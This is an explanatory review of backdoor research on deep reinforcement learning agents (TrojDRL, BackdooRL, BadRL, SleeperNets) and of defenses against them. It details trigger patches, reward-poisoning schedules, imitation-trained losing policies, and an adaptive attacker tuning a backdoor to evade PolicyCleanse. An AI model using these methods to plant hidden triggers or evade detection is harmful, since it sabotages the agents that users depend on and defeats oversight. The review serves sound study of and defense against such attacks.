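# Backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents: TrojDRL, BackdooRL and BadRL

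## From poisoned image classifiers to TrojDRL, 2017 to 2020

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, usually called an agent, by having it try actions in an environment and making those that led to more reward more likely. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker with access to the training puts into a network. A backdoored agent performs its task normally until a particular pattern or event, called the trigger, appears, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Research on backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents began in 2019, two years after the first work on backdoors in image classifiers.

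In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play the Atari game Breakout from the screen image. The player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. The agent plays as well as a normally trained one and survives for about 660 steps, on average, before it loses a life. When a 3×3 patch of pixels appears in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing in the game happens, it loses a life after about 24 steps.

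### The idea from image classification

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who lacks the hardware to train a large network and pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the trained weights if the network is accurate enough on a private set of test images. A dishonest trainer can copy some of the training images, add a small mark to each copy, give the copies a false label and train the network on the mixture. The network learns the ordinary task from the clean images, but it also learns from the marked ones that the mark overrides everything else in the picture. It still passes the user's check because the test images carry no mark.

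In one experiment the mark was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave at least 99.9% of the marked digits the attacker's chosen label. A traffic sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a mark about the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

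This method does not apply directly to an agent, because an agent's training data has no labels that give the right action for each screen. With no labels to falsify, an attacker has to manipulate the reward instead. The agent may receive that reward long after the action that earned it, and each action changes which screens come next.

### Values and advantages

At each time step, the agent receives a state *s* (here, the screen image) from the environment and takes an action *a*, and the environment returns a reward *r*. Kiourti and colleagues scale rewards to between −1 and +1. The agent's policy, written π, maps each state to a probability for each available action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

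The TrojDRL experiments use an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value function V(*s*), the total reward that the agent can expect from state *s* onward if it follows its current policy. A related quantity, Q(*s*, *a*), is the total reward to expect if the agent first takes action *a* in that state. The difference between them is the advantage:

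A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

The advantage *A*(*s*, *a*) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Each training update moves the policy's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) · *A*(*s*, *a*), so actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage become less probable. A reward of +1 doesn't favor any action if every action in that state brings +1, and most of TrojDRL's design follows from this.

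### How TrojDRL trains the backdoor

The attacker in TrojDRL can edit only what passes between the agent and its environment, not the network architecture or the learning algorithm. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) describes this as a man-in-the-middle attack. Kiourti and colleagues define two threat models. The strong attacker is a company that trains the agent on a client's behalf and can alter states, actions and rewards. The weak attacker controls only the environment, such as the client's training simulator, and can alter states and rewards. In the weak case, the client runs the training and can watch it, so the attacker also has to avoid notice.

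At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps the patch onto the state *s*. The poisoned state is (1 − *m*) ∘ *s* + *m* ∘ Δ, where the mask *m* is 1 on the nine pixels of the patch and 0 elsewhere, Δ holds the shade of the patch, and ∘ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker's next step depends on the version of the attack.

In the targeted version, the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action, the target action, whenever the patch appears. The strong attacker alternates between overwriting the agent's choice with the target action and reporting a reward of +1 on one poisoned step, and substituting some other action and reporting −1 on the next. The weak attacker cannot overwrite actions, so it reports +1 if the agent chose the target action and −1 otherwise. Replacing the true reward with a constant in this way is called fixed reward poisoning.

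A small example shows why the −1 matters. Suppose the agent's action at a poisoned step doesn't affect later rewards, which we can then count as zero. The strong attacker has made half the poisoned steps give a reward of +1 and half a reward of −1, so the critic learns a value of about 0 for a poisoned state. The target action then has an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1, and every other action has an advantage of −1 − 0 = −1. Each update pushes the policy toward the target action and away from the rest.

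For the weak attacker, the split between the target action and other actions depends on the agent. If the agent takes the target action on a fraction *p* of poisoned steps, the value is 2*p* − 1 and the target action's advantage is 2 − 2*p*. This advantage is 1.8 when *p* = 0.1 and falls to zero as *p* approaches 1. The weak attacker therefore gets a similar result without changing the agent's actions, provided the agent sometimes tries the target action by chance.

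The assumption about later rewards matters a great deal here. If the agent's choice on a poisoned step changes the rewards it can earn afterwards, those rewards can outweigh a constant poisoned reward. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) later proved in *SleeperNets* that fixed reward poisoning can fail for this reason.

In the untargeted version, the attacker has no preferred action and wants the agent to play badly. On each poisoned step, the attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one and always reports a reward of +1. While the critic predicts less than +1, every randomly drawn action looks better than average, so the updates push the policy toward choosing all actions equally often. Once the critic predicts +1, the advantages fall to zero and this effect stops, leaving a policy that acts almost at random when the patch appears. Kiourti and colleagues list untargeted attacks under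 both threat models, but their pseudocode overwrites the action in every untargeted attack, so the untargeted results seem to apply only to the strong attacker.

The pseudocode has another oddity, which matters for reproducing the work. As printed, it changes the reward on a poisoned step only if the agent took the target action, so the −1 would never occur. This condition is almost certainly a mistake, because the text clearly describes the −1 rule and the authors' later experiments show that the attack fails without it.

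### Results on Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on six games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. For the targeted attacks, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough. With the patch on screen, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. The untargeted attack and smaller patches required more poisoning.

TrojDRL measured the damage by picking a random moment in a game, showing the patch from then on, and counting the states until the agent lost a life. On Breakout the average was 24 for the strong targeted attack, 26 for the weak targeted attack and 20 for the untargeted attack, against 723 for a normal agent shown the same patch. About 20 states pass between paddle hits, so the backdoored agents typically missed the ball the first or second time it came down. Without the patch, the backdoored agents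 lasted between 621 and 741 states and the normal agent 613. These averages are noisy (the standard deviations run from 364 to 549), and a user could not tell the backdoored agents from the normal one by comparing them.

A revised paper, *TrojDRL* (2020), appeared at the Design Automation Conference. It drops Pong and reports, for the other five games, how many triggered states occurred before the agent lost a life and how many points the agent gained between the patch's first appearance and that loss. The table gives the averages, with points in brackets.

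| Game | Strong targeted | Weak targeted | Untargeted | Normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 (1) | 27 (1) | 32 (2) | 822 (250) |
| Qbert | 34 (70) | 35 (658) | 68 (965) | 570 (7,890) |
| Seaquest | 33 (10) | 40 (7) | 124 (32) | 274 (220) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (2) | 140 (13) | 102 (50) | 221 (161) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (0) | 483 (0) | 446 (0) | 664 (13,870) |

Breakout is the most favorable case for the attacker. In Space Invaders, survival times vary so much from run to run that the gap between 140 and 221 means little on its own. In Crazy Climber, where the player scales a building, triggered agents gained no points, even though they survived about two thirds as long as the normal one. Scores are the better guide for this game, because an agent can stop making progress without losing lives.

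The conference paper also shows that the timing of poisoning matters as much as the amount. Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 states on Breakout, all at the start, in the middle, or at the end of training. All three attacks failed, while poisoning the same number spread evenly through training succeeded. Poisoning a million states, a little over 1%, stopped the agent from learning the game at all, which would alert any user. The attack also failed when the researchers gave +1 for the target action but left out the −1 for other actions. They attribute this to the poisoned state acquiring a high value, which makes every action in it look good. The small example above would not have predicted a complete failure, because with 0 in place of −1 the advantages shrink to +0.5 and −0.5 but keep their signs. In a real game, the later rewards are large and uneven, and may obscure the weaker signal.

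For untargeted attacks, the conference paper gives a range of 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned states, or 0.1% to 0.4%, depending on the game. The 0.025% figure in both abstracts therefore applies only to targeted attacks.

### Defenses borrowed from classifiers

By 2019 researchers had several ways to look for backdoors in image classifiers, and Kiourti and colleagues tried two of them on their Breakout agents. They write in their abstract that existing defenses "are not effective in the reinforcement learning setting," but their experimental results were more mixed.

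*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presented one of the defenses. Activation clustering assumes that a poisoned network gives clean and marked images the same label for different reasons, and that its internal activity should reflect this. The defender runs the training data through the network, records the activity of the last hidden layer, and separates the records by label. For each label, an algorithm compresses the records to about ten dimensions and splits them into two groups. These groups tend to be roughly equal in size when the class is clean, but when it is poisoned, one group holds nearly all the marked images. With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the method sorted clean from marked images with 99.97% accuracy.

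The clustering method failed on the Breakout agent. It requires the training data, so a defender can't use it against a strong attacker. Even with the data, one poisoned state in 4,000 was too few to form a group. Kiourti and colleagues made the test easier by raising the poisoned share of the sample to 10%, about the share the method had handled with digit images, but the poisoned states still ended up inside one of the two clean groups. Apparently, the agent chose the target action for two different reasons in ordinary play, and each reason produced its own group. Using three groups did isolate the poisoned states, but a defender would have no way to know that three was the right number.

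This failure is more interesting than the one due to scarcity. Chen and colleagues had worried about classes with several kinds of member, so they tested their method on a class that combined sevens, eights and nines. It still worked almost perfectly, and they suspected this was because a classifier never has to learn the differences within a class. But an agent that moves left in two very different situations may well have to represent both. The evidence for this in TrojDRL comes from one agent on one game.

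The other defense, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, needs no training data, only the trained network and a set of clean images. For each label in turn, an optimizer searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to nearly any image. The backdoor lets a much smaller patch work for the attacker's label than for ordinary labels, so a patch far smaller than the rest indicates a backdoor. The search also produces an approximate copy of the trigger. The basic method assumes that the trigger leads to one label and that most labels are clean.

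With actions in place of labels, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the real patch in the right corner for the targeted Breakout agent. Kiourti and colleagues concede that a defender looking at the result could fairly claim to have found the trigger. For the untargeted agent, it produced four different patches, one for each of the game's actions, and none was the real trigger. This is expected because the untargeted backdoor favors no single action and so creates no shortcut to any of them.

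So one defense failed, and the other worked on the kind of attack it was designed for. The conference abstract therefore says only that untargeted attacks can get around defenses that assume a target, but the body of the paper still contains the broader claim that classifier defenses do not extend to reinforcement learning. Success by visual inspection is also weaker than detection by an automatic test. Neural Cleanse normally flags a label by comparing its patch with those of the other labels. The original experiments had between 10 and 2,622 labels, whereas four actions provide few patches to compare.

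### Which attack came first

The March 2019 preprint presents TrojDRL as, to its authors' knowledge, the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. A month earlier, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) had described a backdoored agent in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* and made a similar claim to be first.

Yang and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding holes, seeing only the squares next to it. Its recurrent network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), carries information from one step to the next. They trained it in two versions of the grid. In the normal version, it earned +1 for reaching the user's destination in one top corner. In the other, a trigger appeared for a single step at a random time, and from then on the reward was for reaching the attacker's destination in the opposite corner. They trained the agent more often on the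 version it was doing worse in. After seeing the trigger once, the trained agent changed its destination for the rest of the episode. TrojDRL's agents don't have a trigger response that lasts like this, and in the survival tests the patch stayed on screen until the agent lost a life.

On a 19×19 grid with 19 holes, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in 96.2% of runs without the trigger, compared with 99.5% for a normal agent. With the trigger, it reached the attacker's destination in 99.4% of runs. The backdoor was less reliable on other grids. On a 7×7 grid with seven holes, the trigger worked only 54.9% of the time, and on an empty 23×23 grid, the agent headed for the attacker's destination without the trigger. Yang and colleagues traced this error to a few memory cells that seemed to store the agent's long-term goal. The trigger normally caused a lasting shift in these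 cells, but an unlucky sequence of ordinary observations could do the same. When the researchers changed the cells by hand, the agent switched destination and still avoided holes as well as before. They suggested that a defender could monitor such cells while the agent runs, but warned that a clean agent might need similar cells for legitimate reasons.

TrojDRL was not the first backdoor attack on a reinforcement learning agent, though the one-month gap suggests that the two groups worked independently. The conference version cites the earlier paper and claims only the first demonstration on A3C, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, but somewhat inconsistently keeps a sentence saying that backdoor attacks have been limited to classification. Kiourti and colleagues also point to the unintended activations as a weakness that their own method avoids. The comparison is not quite even, because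 most of those activations happened on grids unlike the ones used in training, whereas the Atari agents were tested on the same game they were trained on.

Rathbun and colleagues call TrojDRL one of the first such attacks, while Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, still credit it as the first. It has certainly lasted as a test case. Yu and colleagues use its 3×3 patch to illustrate what a trigger is, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) compares a new attack with TrojDRL. Part of the appeal is probably its simplicity, since the whole method consists of a patch, a schedule and two constants. The patch is also its main practical weakness, because someone has to write those nine pixels into the agent's input while the agent is running. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, set out to remove this requirement by using another agent's moves as the trigger.

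## BackdooRL and the first defenses built for agents, 2021 to 2023

An attacker often cannot change the pixels in an agent's input but can act within the agent's view. For example, Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can drive a car in front of a self-driving car's camera but can't remove a landmark from the image. Their method, BackdooRL, therefore uses an opponent-action trigger, which is a sequence of legal moves by another agent in the same environment. They tested it in two-player contests between an attacker-controlled player and the backdoored agent, the victim.

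The idea had partly appeared in a 2020 attack on a traffic control system, in which a malicious car activated the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down. Wang and colleagues regard that attack as a restricted form of observation tampering, because it relied on well-understood traffic physics and the control system did not interact with the cars as an opponent would.

The attacker in BackdooRL is a developer who supplies the victim's policy and can train it in any way, which is more freedom than even TrojDRL's strong attacker had. The user can inspect the program for suspicious structure but can't find a backdoor hidden in the network's weights.

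### Training an agent to lose on cue

The attacker first trains a policy that loses as fast as possible. With the opponent's policy held fixed, the contest becomes an ordinary single-player problem, and the attacker trains the losing policy to maximize

Σ γᵗ (*c* − *R*ₜ)

Here *R*ₜ is the normal reward at step *t*, *c* is a negative constant, and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reversing the sign of *R*ₜ rewards losing, and *c* penalizes every extra step. An agent that stood still would also lose, but more slowly. In a race between four-legged robots, for example, a motionless robot blocks its opponent's path. The trained policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a motionless one, depending on the contest. The largest reduction was in a race between humanoids, from an average of 110 steps to 54.

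The attacker then combines this policy with a winning one in a program that plays to lose if the trigger has occurred and plays to win otherwise. This program would work as it stands, but a user who read the code would see the branch and the variable that controls it, so Wang and colleagues used it only to generate games. The opponent performs the trigger in some games and plays normally in the rest. The program receives a signal when the trigger occurs, but the recorded observations omit this signal.

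Finally, the attacker uses supervised learning to train a single network to imitate the recorded games. The network learns to predict the recorded action from what the agent has observed so far. Since the signal is missing, the network has to recognize the trigger from its effect on the observations. Because the attacker writes the labels, they don't need to manipulate rewards on poisoned steps, as an attacker using TrojDRL does.

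The network needs a memory because the attacker wants a short trigger, which people are less likely to notice, but losing a contest takes many steps. Once the opponent resumes normal play, the current observation may no longer show any sign of the trigger, and a network that responded only to that observation could go back to playing to win. Wang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, the same kind of recurrent network as in Yang and colleagues' grid-crossing agent. An LSTM's memory lasts a few hundred steps at most, so the victim has to lose before the memory of the trigger fades. In a sample of 500 games, most lasted 60 to 70 steps.

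### Results in four contests

The agents competed in a physics simulator, controlling either a two-legged humanoid with 17 joints or a four-legged "ant" with eight. In Run to Goal, two players face each other, and the first to reach the finish line on the far side wins. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a player wins by touching the other and remaining upright after the other falls.

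In all four contests, the trigger was the opponent briefly standing still. Wang and colleagues chose this as a compromise between moves an onlooker would notice and moves a normal opponent might make by accident. The opponent paused at the start of the game, except in Sumo, where it paused about 60 steps in because a match without contact counts as a tie. The table gives the victim's results and its win rate under the trigger after a fine-tuning test.

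| Contest | No trigger: win / tie / loss | Trigger: win / tie / loss | Trigger, after fine-tuning: win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 49.9% / 5.1% / 45.0% | 23.8% / 2.4% / 73.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 47.1% / 0.7% / 52.2% | 9.9% / 69.3% / 20.8% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% / 0% / 50.1% | 17.0% / 0% / 83.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo (Humans) | 28.1% / 42.2% / 29.7% | 10.9% / 54.7% / 34.4% | 22.5% |

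The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, but this did not always help the attacker win. In Run to Goal (Humans), the trigger cut the attacker's wins from 52.2% to 20.8% of games, because 69.3% of triggered games ended in ties. Wang and colleagues' statement that the trigger raises the victim's failure rate by 4% to 33% is true only of the other three contests.

The Sumo result is weaker evidence than it looks because it probably comes from 64 games, not the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues describe for their win rates. All six Sumo percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of games out of 64. With that sample, the drop would be from 18 wins to 7. A small sample might also explain why the victim won only 28.1% of Sumo games without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for a normal agent. In the other contests, performance without the trigger was within about one point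 of normal.

The BackdooRL experiments also lack a control. TrojDRL showed its patch to a normal agent, but BackdooRL does not report how a normal agent fares against an opponent that pauses. A pause should help the other player, so the control might well have made the backdoor look stronger.

Longer pauses generally lowered the victim's win rate more. The ant victim won 40.9% of races after a five-step pause, but only 5.0% after a hundred-step one. In You Shall Not Pass, a five-step pause left the win rate at 27.8%, and a pause of 30 steps or more reduced it to zero. Other triggers also worked, including a shift to the left and a bent left arm.

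Wang and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 10% to 40%, all in Run to Goal (Ants). The victim's win rate under the trigger was 44.2% at 10% poisoning, where the backdoor had little effect, and 26.0% at 40%. These rates can't be compared directly with TrojDRL's 0.025%, because TrojDRL counts single training steps and BackdooRL counts whole games, each many steps long. The attacker in BackdooRL also produces all the training games, so nobody else is there to notice the poisoned ones. The practical limit on the rate is how much losing behavior the network can learn without playing worse in normal games.

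Some evidence suggests that this limit can matter. *BAFFLE* (2022) reports that planting a backdoor by imitation cut the normal performance of Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, by about 43%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that the evaluation team of TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoors, had mixed results with its own multi-agent backdoors. But that team used ordinary data poisoning, so its results provide little evidence about imitation.

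### Why more normal training does not remove the backdoor

A user who suspects a backdoor might train the agent further on clean games. Wang and colleagues tried this with 1,000 games and 200 training passes. Win rates under the trigger rose by 7 to 15 points in three contests and fell by 5 points in Run to Goal (Humans), perhaps because the network overfitted. Another 500 passes changed the win rates by less than one point.

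Their explanation is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in normal games, so fine-tuning can strengthen the winning behavior but provides almost no examples that would correct the losing behavior. If this is right, a defender has to find the trigger, or something that works like it, before training can remove the losing behavior.

### PolicyCleanse: searching for moves that make an agent collapse

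Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PolicyCleanse*, built a defense on this principle. The defender can run the suspect agent in its environment and see its observations and rewards, but has no access to its original training or value network. The method assumes that an activated backdoor makes the agent's reward fall sharply within a few dozen steps. Guo and colleagues tested this assumption on losing policies trained as in BackdooRL. These policies earned less than normal ones even against opponents that stood still or moved at random, and the difference became clear after about 40 steps.

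The defender freezes the suspect agent and trains a second agent to play against it. This searching agent first acts for a performing phase of 40 steps in the ant race or 10 in the humanoid contests, and at each step it receives the negative of the suspect agent's reward. It then stands still for an observing phase of 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards. If the total has collapsed, the searching agent gets a large bonus. Otherwise, it gets a large penalty. Reinforcement learning then makes the searching agent more likely to repeat the moves that preceded a collapse.

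A collapse means that the suspect agent falls over in the humanoid contests, or that its loss of reward is far outside the normal range in the ant race. The defender measures that range in 500 games against a motionless opponent. Guo and colleagues gave each backdoored agent its own random trigger moves. With BackdooRL's original trigger, the motionless opponent would have activated the backdoor in those games and distorted the normal range.

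The starting position affects whether the backdoor activates, so the defender repeats the search with different random seeds, each of which fixes the initial conditions of the game. An agent counts as backdoored if any search succeeds. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 normal agents for each contest and classified all of them correctly within 2,500 training iterations. Single searches succeeded much less often, and the lowest success rates across seeds after 2,000 iterations were 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. Guo and colleagues also report that three seeds are enough to catch every backdoored agent, but that can't apply to the hardest cases, because at 11.6% per seed, three independent searches would succeed only about 31% of the time.

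The moves that the search finds need not match the attacker's trigger, because any moves that cause the same collapse are enough for the repair stage. The defender records games in which these moves make the agent fail, and replaces each of the agent's actions with one that leads to a higher total reward. The defender then retrains the agent to imitate a mixture of corrected and normal games. The corrected games supply the examples that fine-tuning lacked. In all four contests, agents retrained this way had win rates under the trigger at least three percentage points higher than fine-tuned agents.

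According to the appendix to the *PolicyCleanse* preprint (2022), a full search took about six hours on one graphics card, and the repair took close to two. The backdoored Sumo agents were so sensitive that almost any unusual move by an opponent could make them fail, including the searching agent's first attempts, before it had been trained. Guo and colleagues suggest that the backdoored agents had overfitted to normal opponents. High detection rates in Sumo are therefore weak evidence that the search works, and it is also less clear that BackdooRL's Sumo agent had learned its particular trigger.

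Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defense. This attacker makes the losing policy less severe, runs PolicyCleanse against the result, and adjusts the severity until the search fails. The attack evaded detection in all four contests after 10 to 13 rounds of adjustment. However, the changes reduced the backdoor's effectiveness by at least 19.6%, and the victims took 14% to 59% longer to fail. In three contests, the results were close to those with no trigger.

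That trade-off applies to an attacker who wants the victim to lose, but other attackers may have other goals. A backdoor that made a delivery robot visit an extra address on its route might reduce its reward only slightly, leaving no collapse for PolicyCleanse to detect.

PolicyCleanse did less well in a later test. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) ran it on 500 seeds with 1,000 games per search. It found a trigger on 60.9% of seeds in the humanoid race and 59.5% in the ant race. Random moves succeeded on 3.0% of seeds with humanoids and 58.6% with ants, so the trained search was hardly better than chance in the ant race. Guo and colleagues had not tested random search on its own. They reported a higher figure for humanoids, about 80%, but used three times as many games.

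Chen, Chin and colleagues replaced the searching agent with a tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of opponent moves and explores the most damaging ones further. It found triggers on 99.7% of seeds with humanoids and 94.6% with ants. In their test of the repairs, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of races under the trigger without a defense and 39.7% after PolicyCleanse's retraining, compared with 47.0% for a normal agent. The undefended figure in the original BackdooRL experiment was 9.9%, so the backdoor in this test was much weaker.

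### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

PolicyCleanse requires playing many games and retraining the network. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) considered a user who can't retrain a downloaded policy but has to make it safe to use. Their defense filters the agent's observations. It applies to observation triggers, such as TrojDRL's patch, and they explicitly set opponent-action triggers aside as a different problem.

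Any observation, even an image, is a list of *D* numbers and so a point in a *D*-dimensional space. Clean observations occupy only part of this space. In Breakout, for instance, some regions of the screen never change during play, so a patch placed there moves the observation in a direction that clean observations never take. If the defender removes that direction, the patch disappears and the rest of the screen is unchanged.

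To find the directions, the defender runs the agent in an environment known to be free of triggers and collects *n* observations. Their covariance matrix records how the *D* numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors are independent directions of variation, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. The defender keeps the *d* directions with the largest eigenvalues, which span the safe subspace *E*. From then on, the defender projects every observation onto *E* before passing it to the policy. For a clean state *s* and a trigger *f* that lies entirely outside *E*,

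Proj(*s* + *f*) = Proj(*s*) + Proj(*f*) = Proj(*s*)

The agent therefore takes the same action with the trigger as without it.

Bharti and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward this filtering can cost. Let *V*\* be the value of the best policy in a clean environment, and *V* the value of the filtered policy while the attacker is using the trigger. With enough clean observations, and with high probability,

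*V*\* − *V* ≤ *L* / (1 − γ)² · √(λ*d*₊₁ + … + λ*D*) + ε

The square root measures the ordinary variation that the projection removes. More data cannot reduce this term, but the term is zero if clean observations never vary outside *E*. The second term, ε, comes from estimating *E* from a sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The guarantee requires the downloaded policy to be optimal when no trigger is present. The policy must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the observation can change the action probabilities only by a limited amount, which *L* measures. Clean observations must stay within a bounded range outside *E* and have few extreme values. The attacker may choose a different trigger at every step, but each one must lie entirely outside *E*, and the observations the agent receives must have a bounded average size. The defender must also know *d*, and the smallest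 eigenvalue kept must be clearly larger than the largest one discarded.

The number of observations required grows in proportion to *D* / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²). With a typical γ of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 100 million. The experiments used far fewer observations, so the theorem is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for guaranteeing results at those sample sizes.

Those experiments covered two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent read 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger set one byte, which is always zero in normal play, to 255. The backdoored agent then walked up to its opponent and let itself be hit. In Breakout, a 6×6 square in the top left made the agent stop moving. The filtered agents recovered their clean performance in both games while the trigger was active. This required at most 24 sampled observations in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout.

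The choice of *d* matters because keeping too few directions removes information the agent needs, and keeping too many lets the trigger through. To choose *d*, Bharti and colleagues looked for the first steep drop in the sizes of the directions. It came after 24 of the 32 dimensions in Boxing and at about 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout.

Chen, Chin and colleagues later confirmed that the projection works against patches. On Breakout, it raised the triggered agent's score from 16.3 to 21.5, close to the agent's 22.9 without a trigger or a defense. On Pong, it raised the score from 0.03 to 0.97, compared with a clean score of 1.00. Triggered agents scored higher with the projection than with the other three defenses tested.

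The weak point is the condition that the trigger lies outside *E*, because an attacker can choose a trigger that violates it. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) trained a Breakout agent with a missing brick as the trigger. This particular gap is practically impossible under the game's rules, but bricks often disappear in normal play, so the projection has to preserve such changes. The defense still removed a white square from the corner, but it did not fill in the missing brick, and the agent's performance did not recover. Changing *d* made little difference. The procedure also took several days, longer than training the agent.

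*TooBadRL* (2025) describes a similar failure outside Atari. On four simulated control tasks, projection lowered a combined score of the attack's success and the agent's normal performance by less than 6%, probably because the optimized triggers used features that the agent needs for its task. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) still assumes that triggers are confined to directions outside the safe subspace. Under that assumption, it applies projection to agents that manage mobile networks and reports full recovery from as few as eight clean observations.

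The two defenses therefore cover different attacks. PolicyCleanse searches only through an opponent's moves, so it would not find a patch, while a projection would probably keep the observations produced by an opponent that stands still. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), two of whom had worked on BackdooRL, judged in *BIRD* that the early defenses had "very limited generalizability and scalability." Their method reconstructs the trigger by optimization and then removes the backdoor from the network. Chen, Chin and colleagues list it as covering both patches and opponents' moves, but it requires a clean environment and access to the network's parameters.

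## BadRL, the theory of reward poisoning, and runtime defenses, 2023 to 2026

TrojDRL's attacker poisons training steps at regular intervals, whether or not the agent's next action matters. In Breakout, the next action often doesn't matter, because the ball is far from the paddle and the agent has time to correct a bad move. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) poisons only the steps on which a wrong action would most reduce the agent's reward.

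### Attack value

They measure this cost with a quantity called attack value:

attack value(*s*) = Q\*(*s*, best action) − Q\*(*s*, target action)

Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterward. The attack value is therefore the expected reward an optimal agent would lose by taking the target action once.

In an invented example from Breakout, the target action is to stand still. In one state, the ball has just left the paddle and is rising toward the bricks. The best action is worth 12.0 points and standing still is worth 11.9, because the agent can catch up later. The attack value is the difference, 0.1. In another state, the ball is about to pass to the right of the paddle. Moving right is worth 12.0 points, but standing still loses a life and is worth only 7.0. The attack value is 5.0, so a triggered step here does 50 times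 as much damage as in the first state.

During training, the attacker keeps a list of the attack values seen so far and poisons a step only if its value ranks near the top. The attacker sets the rewards by the same rule as in TrojDRL. After deployment, the attacker again shows the trigger only at steps with high attack values.

The attacker needs a simulator of the task to estimate Q\*. Cui and colleagues assume unlimited use of one and give the example of an attacker who collects driving data in the area where the victim's self-driving car operates. Rathbun and colleagues object that an attacker is unlikely to have this access when the victim trains on a private task.

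BadRL also replaces the fixed patch with a trigger tuned to the agent. The tuning is meant to make learning the backdoor resemble learning the game, so that ordinary training does not gradually erase the backdoor and the attacker can poison fewer steps. Cui and colleagues say their attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm, but Rathbun and colleagues point out that the tuning requires access to the gradients of the victim's network. BadRL therefore needs less poisoning than TrojDRL, but its attacker must know more about the victim.

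The BadRL experiments covered Pong, Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, with poisoning rates of 0.002% to 0.003%. In all four games, the agents poisoned by BadRL took the target action on 100% of triggered steps. On Breakout, agents poisoned by TrojDRL at the same rate did so on 26.78% of triggered steps, about the 25% expected from choosing at random among the game's four actions. BadRL's trigger reduced the Breakout score by 84.9%, and TrojDRL's by 3.1%.

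In this comparison, TrojDRL used about an eighth of the poisoning that Kiourti and colleagues had used when they reported success rates of 99% to 100%. The result shows that TrojDRL needs more poisoning than BadRL, but not that it fails on Breakout. Cui and colleagues also report that BadRL shows its trigger only half as often as TrojDRL after deployment, but this is largely because their test kept TrojDRL's patch on until it had appeared twice as often as BadRL's trigger or the game had ended. The choice of trigger matters at such low poisoning rates. A version of BadRL that tuned its triggers by a different criterion succeeded 100% of the time on Pong but 0.43% of the time on Breakout.

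Neither Neural Cleanse nor the projection defense stopped BadRL.

### Why a constant reward can fail

BadRL changed which steps the attacker poisons but kept fixed reward poisoning. Rathbun and colleagues proved that for any constant reward, however large, there are environments in which the attack fails. They constructed one example in which the agent does not learn the target action and another in which it learns to play worse when no trigger is present.

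In the first example, the agent sees the trigger in its starting state and has two choices. The target action earns +*c* from the attacker and nothing afterwards. The other action earns −*c* but leads to a state in which the agent can collect +*c* on every later step. With *c* = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the totals are:

- target action: 1
- other action: −1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = −1 + 9 = 8

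A well-trained agent will choose the other action, so the backdoor fails. Raising *c* to 100 multiplies both totals by 100, which doesn't change the agent's choice. The printed proof mistakenly leaves the first later reward undiscounted and concludes that the attack fails when γ is above 1/2. The correct threshold is 2/3, but γ is typically about 0.99, so the attack still fails.

In the second example, the attacker's bonus makes a detour worthwhile because the longer route passes through more states that might be poisoned. The agent then takes the detour even without the trigger, but only if γ exceeds 1 minus the poisoning rate. With γ at 0.99, the attacker would have to poison more than 1% of steps, far more than in the Atari experiments, so this example matters less in practice.

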